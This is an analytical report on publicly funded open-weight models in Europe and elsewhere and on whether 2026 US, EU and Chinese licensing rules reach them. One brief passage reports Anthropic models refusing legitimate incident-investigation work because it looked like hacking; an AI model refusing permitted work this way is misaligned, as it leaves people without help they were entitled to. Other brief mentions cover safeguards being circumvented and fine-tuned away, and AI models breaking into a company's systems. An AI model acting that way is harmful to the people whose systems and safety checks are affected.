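It also makes the models easier to spread. Prelude's weights take up about 18 gigabytes and fit on a single high-end gaming graphics card, while BLOOM needed eight data-centre chips. A government trying to stop its residents from using a model like BLOOM could have monitored the few organisations with the hardware to run it, but for Prelude it would have to monitor people's home computers.

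### Training from scratch and adapting

A team can train a model from scratch, starting with random weights and using only its own training run, or adapt someone else's trained model by downloading the weights and training them further, usually on text in the languages it cares about.

Adapting an existing model takes far less compute than training one from scratch. If a team trains a finished 70-billion-parameter model on another 300 billion tokens of regional text, this takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula, a fiftieth of what it took to train Apertus-70B. The team also starts with what the original developer taught the model, including skills in programming and mathematics that the regional text could not have supplied.

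The main European projects chose the expensive option of training models from scratch. BLOOM, EuroLLM-22B, Prelude and Apertus were all trained this way, and EUROPA is supposed to be. Prelude's design closely follows the published design of Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenEuroLLM trained its own weights, however, so Alibaba can't withdraw or alter anything that Prelude needs.

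Outside Europe, two of the best-known public projects adapt existing models. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, trained the first SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch in 2023, but has since built newer ones on Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Latam-GPT, which Chile's national AI centre leads with partners across Latin America, started from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Both projects add a great deal of local text and knowledge, but the quality of their next versions depends heavily on what a few companies in the United States and China decide to publish.

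Those companies could stop releasing open models. Octave Klaba, the head of OVHcloud, gave this as a reason for training Olala from scratch, saying in ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model* that Europeans can't rely on "the generosity of certain labs" for open models in the years to come. A project that adapts their models would keep the weights it had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind each year.

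This greatly affects what a licensing regime could achieve. Suppose the United States required a licence to publish the weights of strong models, and refused one to Meta or Google. The next Latam-GPT would then have to start from an older American model or a foreign one, so the American rule would affect a project in Chile even though the United States has no authority over it. The effect on EuroLLM or Prelude would be much smaller. Even projects that adapt existing models could get around the rule as long as someone else kept publishing weights, and SEA-LION's use of Qwen shows that changing suppliers is practical.

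But training from scratch doesn't entirely remove the dependence. EuroLLM's developers used other companies' models to write part of their training data. For the last phase of the main training, they used a Qwen model to rewrite and answer mathematics questions, and a larger Qwen model to grade the answers. They kept the roughly 1.7 million examples that scored at least 9 out of 10. They also used Google's Gemma to write multiple-choice questions from the same material. To teach the model to follow instructions, they collected prompts from public datasets, generated replies with several open models, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and used another model to pick the best reply to each prompt.

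So EuroLLM-22B learned some of its mathematics and conversation from examples written by American and Chinese models. It depends on those models less than if it had been built on their weights, because the developers already have the examples and a different model could have written them, though perhaps less well. But if the strongest open models disappeared, projects like EuroLLM would lose a cheap source of good training data and would probably improve more slowly.

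### Why governments pay

The funders give several reasons for supporting these models, and language is the most concrete. *EuroLLM-22B* argues that most leading models are closed or only partly open, and that the fully open ones tend to favour English or a few other widely used languages. A company has little commercial reason to improve its model's Maltese. The EU has 24 official languages and a political duty to treat them alike, which is why EuroLLM and EUROPA both promise to cover all 24.

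Adapting a foreign model can do much to meet that goal, as SEA-LION shows. It does less for independence, the reason politicians stress most for funding these models. At Amalia's launch, Portugal's prime minister, Luís Montenegro, said the model would bring "greater sovereignty and less dependence". When the University of Edinburgh announced EuroLLM-22B, it warned that the large foreign developers' models may not always be available. CNA reports growing concern in Europe over American export controls on the models of Anthropic, a leading US developer. It also reports that Italy and Czechia have restricted remote use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek but still allow people to run copies hosted locally. That policy is possible only because DeepSeek publishes its weights, and it helps explain why governments that worry about foreign suppliers pay for models they can download and keep.

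Research is a less prominent reason, but the results are easier to check. OpenEuroLLM's stated goals include sharing its methods and intermediate results as well as its models, so that other teams don't have to repeat the work. After Soofi S was released in 2026, outsiders who examined its published training data found rephrased questions from GPQA, a science test on which the developers had reported the model's score. The developers, who hadn't noticed the problem, dropped the test, recalculated the results for all 16 models in their comparison, and said the ranking stayed the same. If the data had been secret, the error would probably have gone undetected.

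The Commission also expects an economic return, and its call for EUROPA names manufacturing, healthcare and autonomous systems as fields that should benefit. In Domyn's announcement, Sharka says the expertise and infrastructure that come out of the project are even more important than the model. A country can use that expertise to build another large model even if the first one is poor.

The projects have only partly achieved the goal of independence. Europeans who have Prelude's weights can keep using them whatever happens abroad. But Prelude was trained on Nvidia chips, and AMD owns the company that co-leads the consortium. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom UA.News cites on Canada's decision to join EuroHPC, sees shared computing as an obvious area for middle powers to cooperate in, but cautions that it does not yet make them less dependent on the United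 States, where companies are building far larger clusters.

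## The licensing rules of 2026 and whether they cover these projects

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has a general requirement that developers get permission before training or releasing an AI model, though both can block particular models. In June the US government used export law to take two models off the market for about three weeks, and since August the European Commission has had the power to order a model's withdrawal. China vets chatbots before the public can use them. Most of these rules do not cover publicly funded open models, some because the models are open and others because the developers earn too little.

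### An order that disclaims licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified way of testing how capable AI models are at cyber operations, and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together.

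The threshold is based on capability, as Altman suggested in 2023, but the tests are secret, so a developer can find out whether its model is "covered" only by asking the government.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can do under section 3, but it does not affect the powers Congress had already given them in other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

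### Export controls on two American models

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another US company had warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. An attacker who did so could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models.

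Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, which made the export rule in effect a domestic ban.

The letter's legal basis was questionable. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also counted remote use of a model as an export, although the department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. Letters of this type are fairly routine for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter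 struck down.

A second letter, on 26 June, let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again. Lutnick then withdrew all the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. DW reports that Anthropic planned to make Fable available worldwide the day after the controls were withdrawn.

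OpenAI avoided such a letter. Also on 26 June, it launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman wrote on X that this was "bad news" and that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. About two weeks later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

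### The unpublished framework

The White House showed industry the finished framework on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it from people who attended the briefings or spoke to attendees. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's own employees would have limited access.

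The framework has no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk. In September, a source described the system to Axios as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model, "you know what I mean" (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the text was still unpublished in mid-October.

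The framework does not cover open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American companies that their Chinese competitors' open models are also excluded. This exclusion may not last, since Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told industry they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

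Some developers of open models dislike being left out of the government's voluntary review. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) describes their fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. A voluntary review can thus work as a mark of approval that open models cannot get.

### Does it amount to licensing?

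The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, who also wrote about the open questions, argues that the government's steps together create a licensing regime, though no single step does. In his account, the export controls showed every developer what the government could do to a company that displeased it. After that, a "request" to delay a launch was hard to refuse, and the secret framework made such requests routine. Conner mainly worries that an administration that decides in secret who gets a model early could abuse that power by favouring its political allies or holding up a company while a competitor launches.

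The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank and a persistent critic of Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also complained to Fortune about a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), several senators asked the administration to explain its policy and to work with Congress to put a public framework into law.

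The administration can cite section 3(c) to support its position that the programme is voluntary. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, rejected regulation altogether at a conference in August. The Straits Times quotes him as warning that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation" and be obsolete within 48 hours. He wanted a flexible structure in which companies and the government share information.

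The critics are right that one model, GPT-5.6, was subject to de facto licensing. OpenAI held it back until officials agreed to a wider launch, even though no statute required this. Anthropic's case was different because the government imposed an actual licence requirement, but only after the models were in use. It is harder to judge whether the United States now has a standing licensing system. That depends on what would happen to a developer who declined to take part, and two cases in one month don't settle it.

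Both cases involved American companies with closed models and a lot of business to lose. The US government has much less leverage over a European university that releases its model weights for free.

### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

Congress has not passed a frontier safety law, but members of both parties have proposed several. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated it in June as part of a 269-page draft, then introduced it on its own on 23 July. It would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about the models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

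The bill doesn't require permission in advance. However, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order could in principle stop a training run.

Democrats won both chambers in November, and the bill may change before the new Congress takes it up. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill without Obernolte's agreement. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

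The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Asianet Newsable, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports thresholds of more than $100 million in computing power for a system and at least $500 million in annual revenue from such systems. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day. A company that had published its model's weights could shut down only the copies on its own servers.

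Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the framework behind it, which covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks, or models that escape their developers' control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would bear the burden of proof before a federal judge in Washington, whereas a licensing authority can simply withhold its consent.

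The proposal closest to a licensing regime is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a federal agency to protect the public from AI risks. Its chances look poor for now because a Republican is in the White House.

States have moved faster. California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's higher threshold. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those that, with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar thresholds.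 Neither law makes developers wait for approval. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. Trahan's office told Saxena that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would replace all three state laws with federal rules.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is stricter than anything in force in America, and it applies to foreign models released in the EU as well as to European ones. Its four basic duties for providers of general-purpose models are to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

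Free and open models are exempt from the documentation duty and the duty to inform other companies. To qualify, the provider must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and must publish the weights and information about the architecture and use. The provider must still have a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. OpenEuroLLM published Prelude's training data in full, so summarizing it takes little extra work. The copyright policy may take more work, because rights holders can see more easily than usual what data the developers of a fully open model used.

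The exemption does not apply to a model that poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it judges that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

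These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a consortium with no sales, the maximum is therefore €15 million, about 40% of OpenEuroLLM's budget.

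These rules do not amount to a licence, because the provider of a systemic-risk model only has to notify the Commission and can continue training without waiting for a reply. The provider also decides when the model is ready to release, and the Commission needs a reason to intervene. If the model is open, an order to withdraw it would not affect copies already downloaded.

Prelude shows how awkwardly the timing fits open development. By the Commission's 10²³ test, the model became general-purpose after about 1.8 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the way through its training:

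10²³ ÷ (6 × 9.09 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹² tokens

The version that OpenEuroLLM uploaded after a trillion tokens of training had used about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, which was below that level. Later uploads were above it. OpenEuroLLM labelled the unfinished versions a research artifact, and the Act exempts models that serve only scientific research. But IlSoftware.it's *L'Europa pubblica Prelude 9B* notes that Prelude's software licence permits commercial use, so the exemption would be hard to claim for the finished model.

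### China

China regulates AI services more than the models behind them. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers most chatbots. Organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China are exempt.

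Formally, this is registration. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that it became licensing when regulators began withholding approval until a model's safety and political content satisfied them. The institute opposes government vetting in the US, so the comparison serves its case, but its description of the mechanism is plausible because a company that can't launch without a completed filing needs the regulator's consent.

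OpenEuroLLM could publish Prelude without asking for the Chinese government's permission, but a Chinese company that built a public chatbot on Prelude would have to register the chatbot. A draft Chinese export ban would apply to models that leave China.

### EUROPA's two possible sizes

Whether the EU's stricter duties will apply to EUROPA depends on design choices that Domyn has not announced. Suppose it trains the model on 15 trillion tokens, the same amount as Apertus. If the model uses all 400 billion parameters for every token:

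C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If it uses 40 billion:

C = 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The first result is more than three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and the second is a little over a third of it. If trained on 15 trillion tokens, the model would cross the threshold at about 111 billion active parameters.

The prize gives some idea of which case is more realistic. JUPITER has about 24,000 AI chips. If each one performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a good speed for a large run, the machine would do about 8.3 × 10²³ operations a day. Training the version with 40 billion active parameters would take a little over four days, and training the version that uses all 400 billion would take about 43. EuroHPC is offering the equivalent of about nine days on its entire network. Training the second version in that time would require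 the power of nearly five JUPITERs, which the network probably doesn't have. Domyn would have to pay for the rest of the computing time or train on less text.

So EUROPA will more likely resemble the smaller case. It could still cross the threshold. JUPITER would need only about 12 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, and nine days on the full network may come close to that amount.

### The models against the rules

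The table shows how each rule would apply to the finished models and to both versions of EUROPA. The entries for the American bills are based on the assumption that Congress passes them as proposed and that they apply to foreign developers, which is far from certain.

| Rule | Prelude 9B | Apertus-70B | EUROPA, 400 billion active | EUROPA, 40 billion active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | 5.5 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
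| US export controls of June 2026 (withdrawn) | No: named two Anthropic models | No | No | No |
| US August framework (voluntary) | No: open model | No: open model | No: open model | No: open model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly | Unlikely |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | No: revenue | No: revenue | No: revenue | No: revenue |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No: revenue and spending | No: revenue and spending | No: revenue and spending | No: revenue and spending |
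| California and New York | No: below 10²⁶ | No: below 10²⁶ | No: below 10²⁶ | No: below 10²⁶ |
| EU general-purpose duties | Yes, reduced for open models | Yes, reduced for open models | Yes, in full | Yes, reduced for open models |
| EU systemic-risk duties | No | No | Yes | No, unless the Commission designates it |
| China's registration rule | Only for public services in China | Only for public services in China | Only for public services in China | Only for public services in China |
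| Government permission before release | None | None | None | None |

The FRONTIER Act's coverage of these projects is the least clear because its duties depend on what a system can do. Prelude, which only continues text, is far from the kind of system the Act's sponsors have in mind, but EUROPA might not be if it succeeds.

The revenue thresholds suit publicly funded projects least. They spare start-ups from duties meant for large companies, and they are based on the assumption that any developer who can afford to train a dangerous model also earns a lot from AI. A publicly funded project can train such a model without that income. OpenEuroLLM, for example, gives its models away. Even if a regulator counted its whole budget as revenue, the total over the life of the project would be less than a tenth of the annual revenue at which the Kill Switch Act would apply. The bill would not cover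 a similar consortium even if it trained the world's strongest model next year.

Domyn is a partial exception, because it is a business. Sky TG24's *Intelligenza artificiale, rilasciato il language model Domyn Small* (2026) reports that Domyn offers its other models to regulated industries, so it has AI revenue that a regulator could count. Nothing suggests that this revenue is near $500 million a year.

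Two of the American rules have tests other than revenue that a publicly funded project could one day meet. Anthropic's draft would cover a developer of very large models that spent over $1 billion a year on AI research, regardless of its revenue. California's basic reporting duties depend only on compute, so a publicly funded project above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to provide a report and incident notices, though not the safety framework that developers with higher revenue must publish.

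The threshold for spending on computing is much lower than the one for revenue, but OpenEuroLLM currently does not meet it either. According to OpenEuroLLM (2025), the project has received over 10 million chip-hours on four EuroHPC machines. To reach the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold, each hour would have to cost about $10, several times what cloud companies usually charge for such chips. The project will also divide those hours among many models.

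### Who answers for a consortium

When the AI Act covers a public model, its duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under their own name. Giving a model away counts as placing it on the market, and a public authority can be a provider. A website that hosts the model's files generally isn't one, so Hugging Face would not be responsible for a modern BLOOM merely because people downloaded it there.

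Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, but sometimes the consortium itself is, and the Commission decides case by case. For Prelude, this suggests that the provider is Charles University in Prague, where Jan Hajič coordinates the project. Lupa.cz reports that the consortium also includes companies such as Aleph Alpha and LightOn, which may have more experience with regulators than the university's mathematics faculty. On the usual reading, though, the Commission would contact the university, and the partners would have to agree among themselves who paid any fine.

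EUROPA's provider is easier to identify, at least on paper. Domyn leads the consortium and already publishes models under its own name, so it would normally be the provider. If EuroHPC or the Commission released the model under a European brand instead, a public body might become responsible for complying with EU law. Apertus comes from two universities outside the EU. Foreign providers normally have to appoint a representative in the EU, but providers of open models are exempt unless the model falls into the systemic-risk category.

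California's law covers the person who trained the model or started the training, rather than the one who put it on the market. In a consortium these may be different organisations, since one partner can write the training code, another run the supercomputer and a third publish the weights.

Responsibility for a model can also pass to someone else after release. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. For Prelude, that threshold is about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. A hobbyist who removes a safeguard with a few hours of fine-tuning uses far less compute than that and takes on none of the provider's duties.

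BigScience would have been the hardest case because it had no legal entity. An authority could have written to GENCI or Hugging Face, but either could have replied that BLOOM belonged to BigScience. The newer European projects have grant agreements, which at least identify organizations a regulator can contact.

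## The view that such projects make licensing futile

No American law required OpenEuroLLM to ask permission before it published Prelude, yet anyone in Ohio with a good graphics card could download the model and run it. Some critics conclude from cases like this that a national licence is futile. In full, their argument runs:

1. A country's licence requirement binds only developers within its jurisdiction.
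2. Other governments will pay for AI models and publish the weights.
3. Published weights cross borders at almost no cost.
4. So the licence burdens domestic developers without keeping the capability out of the country.

Different critics supply different parts of this, and most of them rely more on falling costs or private companies than on public projects.

### Falling costs

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor begin with the problem of enforcement. Malicious developers would ignore a licence requirement, so a government would have to monitor data centres. That works only while training takes an unusual amount of computing, and the cost of reaching any given performance keeps falling. They report that training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper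 between 2012 and 2019, with the cost halving about every 15 months. They also cite Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates that was then among the most capable open language models. Its developers trained it in two months on fewer than 400 chips, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that anyone could train such a model for less than $1 million.

According to their footnote, Falcon took 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 60 days. That is about 553,000 chip-hours, roughly half of what BLOOM took. At the cloud prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, this would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Their estimate therefore holds only at a price near the bottom of the range, though they note that bulk buyers usually pay less. These figures exclude salaries and failed experiments, but even $2.3 million is a small sum for a government.

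Narayanan and Kapoor say that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible. But they think enforcement would require extraordinary powers unless every capable developer complied voluntarily, and that such licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time".

Jeremy Howard, the founding researcher of the non-profit fast.ai, replied directly to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He put the price of training a leading model at about $100 million, which most governments could afford. He argued that people without the money could steal a model or pool their gaming computers to train one.

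Howard assumed, however, that a government or company with its own powerful model could not offer it to the public without breaking the proposed rules. He worried about private copies held by the powerful. A publicly funded open project removes that limit because it can work in a country where the rules don't apply and post the weights online.

### Thierer and Falcon

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who complained in 2026 about de facto licensing, comes closest to arguing that public funding makes licensing futile. Thierer (2023) wrote mainly about worldwide bans and pauses in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, calling them futile because many nations would never agree to them. He also pointed to government spending on computing. Britain announced £900 million for AI research computing and a new supercomputer in March 2023, the same month that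 a widely publicised open letter called for a six-month pause on the largest training runs. Thierer predicted that governments would ignore any call to limit their computing power.

Thierer's *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments* (2024), written for a US Commerce Department inquiry into open models, adds the example of Falcon 180B. Meta released Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, in July 2023. Less than two months later, a research centre backed by the UAE government released Falcon 180B, about 2.5 times as large. Thierer concluded that American supremacy in open models had lasted less than two months, and that no American rule for open models would limit what other countries develop.

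He judged supremacy by parameter count and wrongly called Llama 2 the biggest open-source model yet. BLOOM, released a year earlier, had 176 billion parameters. It would have suited his argument better than Falcon in one respect, because it was multinational, while Falcon came from a single state's research centre. But BLOOM performed only about as well as an early GPT-3, which shows that a model's size is weak evidence of its capability.

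Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023) ranked Falcon 180B behind GPT-4 and level with Google's PaLM 2, and called it one of the few robust models with public funding. So for a while in late 2023, a government was giving away a model near the top of the field.

Thierer also objects to licensing for reasons unrelated to Falcon. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports his view that catching unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance, and his doubt that China would follow the same rules. Chatham House cites BLOOM as evidence that the move towards closed models is not inevitable, but that claim concerns whether open models will survive rather than whether licensing can work.

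R Street has since shifted its evidence from public projects to Chinese companies. Thierer's 2025 essays, which R Street attached to a submitted statement, are about DeepSeek's R1. R Street's *Model Panic* relies on GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and puts it within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. Zhipu released the model on 13 June 2026, the day after the Commerce Department's letter restricting Anthropic's models.

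### The arguments of 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent statement is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. Many of them make or host open models, or sell to people who use them. Earlier that month, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained to Fortune (2026) of "regulation without transparent or complete rules" after the government restricted Anthropic's models and pressed OpenAI to delay its own.

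The letter's signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that concentrating AI in a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing. They mention neither licensing nor publicly funded models, though a licence requirement for publishing weights could easily be the kind of restriction they oppose.

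Driving innovation overseas is a different problem from futility. Thierer uses the term "innovation arbitrage" for developers moving to whichever country treats them best. In that case the licence helps to create the foreign supply of models. The futility argument depends only on a foreign supply that exists anyway, and the Swiss universities behind Apertus don't have to move to escape an American licence.

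Two other American commentaries are mainly about leadership. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open-weight models would cede the lead in them to other countries. It also gives a good example of how easily weights cross borders. When OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a Franco-American company, in July 2026, the company first tried to investigate with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because it looked like hacking. It then switched to GLM 5.2, which had been released in China only weeks earlier, using a version compressed by the American chipmaker Nvidia.

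Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face. It argues that if the United States shut down its own open-weight development, Chinese progress probably wouldn't slow and more of the world would build on Chinese models. It grants that export controls "may buy time" but argues that restrictions can't decide who leads.

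*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, bases its argument on proportionality rather than foreign supply. It argues that licensing and liability rules fall hardest on open developers, who can't monitor or withdraw a model after release, and that governments should impose such rules only when they have confident evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. The essay would still accept requiring developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government testing institutes and document the decision to publish.

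The essay also concedes that open models at the frontier "aren't inevitable", because if progress depends on scale, only a few rich companies will be able to build frontier models, and those companies may stop giving them away. This weakens the futility argument, since on that view the danger of restrictions is that they might succeed.

### What a government backer adds

Companies can change their minds about publishing their models. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI approved its open model, GPT-OSS, partly because it was weaker than the company's closed models, and that Meta delayed its largest open model and hinted that it might charge for later ones.

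A government may have reasons other than sales to publish a model. According to a TIME article on Readly (2024), Falcon cost several million dollars to train. Faisal Al Bannai, who ran the Abu Dhabi agency that paid for it, reasoned that a better reputation for the UAE would be a sufficient return. The EU went further with EUROPA by making open weights a condition of the prize.

Governments are also harder to punish than companies. In July 2026 the White House's science adviser accused Moonshot, a Chinese company, of training its K3 model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Within hours, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, the treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding offenders to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. A Chinese company accused of theft is an easy target for such measures, but to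 treat OpenEuroLLM the same way, Washington would have to sanction a university in Prague and supercomputing centres in Italy and Spain over a model that the EU had helped pay for. Thierer himself stressed that the UAE is not an adversary.

Although allies are harder to sanction, they are easier to talk to. Thierer grants that the United States has "considerable leverage with some nations", which surely include its allies. A state that pays for AI may also regulate it. Brookings (2022) observed that BLOOM's use of a French government supercomputer made it "more exposed" to the EU's coming rules. A new government can also cut a project's funding.

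So public funding does more to make the supply of open models dependable than to make the models strong. As long as Chinese companies release stronger models for free, a government that licenses AI development would face much the same problem even if every public project closed. The public projects would matter far more if those companies stopped releasing their models.

### Whether the conclusion follows

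Even if the premises are all true, foreign governments could publish many models without publishing one that does what the licence guards against. Prelude is nothing like the Anthropic models that the Commerce Department restricted in June 2026, so the fact that Americans can download it is no evidence against a licence for models of that kind. The critics need the further premise that some government will publish, soon enough to matter, a model with the capability the licence guards against.

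How much such projects undermine licensing depends on where the government sets its compute threshold. EuroLLM-22B and Prelude would undermine a licensing requirement that started at 10²³ FLOP, but not one that started at 10²⁶ FLOP.

The timing depends largely on money. Suppose a model costs C to train today, the cost of matching it falls by a factor of r each year, and a foreign government is willing to spend B, which is less than C. That government can afford to match the model after

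t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(r) years

Narayanan and Kapoor's 44-fold fall over seven years gives an r of about 1.7. If C is Howard's $100 million and B is $20 million, roughly the EU's contribution to OpenEuroLLM, the wait is about three years. If costs fell threefold each year, it would be about a year and a half, and a government prepared to spend the full $100 million could start at once. These are only illustrations, since the 44-fold figure comes from image recognition and Howard's price dates from 2023. But they show that falling costs are evidence that licensing would cause a delay, not that it would have no effect.

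The value of a few years' delay depends on what people can do with the time, though Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a small benefit. If a model is good at finding software flaws, two years would let companies find and fix many of them before attackers had anything similar. Requiring a licence for each new generation of models could create the same delay each time. It is harder to say what anyone would do with two years if a model's main danger is cheap propaganda.

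In his comparison with arms control, Thierer notes that over 30 countries refused to sign the 1997 treaty against land mines. Most countries did sign, though, and each one that stops making mines leaves fewer in the world, so a rule can have an effect without stopping everyone. The critics have a stronger case with AI models, because once a single government publishes a model, everyone can have it, however many other governments hold back. A licence could keep a capability out of general use for years and then lose that effect in a day.

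This view assumes that a licence applies only in the country that issues it. That is true under present law, but governments could change the law. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed extending standards, licensing and liability globally. Thierer thinks such agreements are unlikely to hold.

Licensing may also have aims that it can achieve even when people can download a foreign model. Under the approval regulation that Carpenter (2024) examines, officials would learn from the required experiments what a domestic model can do before its public release, even if a foreign consortium published something similar. Licensing can also make a known company answerable for a model, which helps people harmed by it find someone to sue.

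*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) presents licensing as a way to prevent the deployment of dangerous models. If the law requires a licence to offer a model as a service, a company in Chicago that hosts a foreign model would need one too, but people who run the model at home would not.

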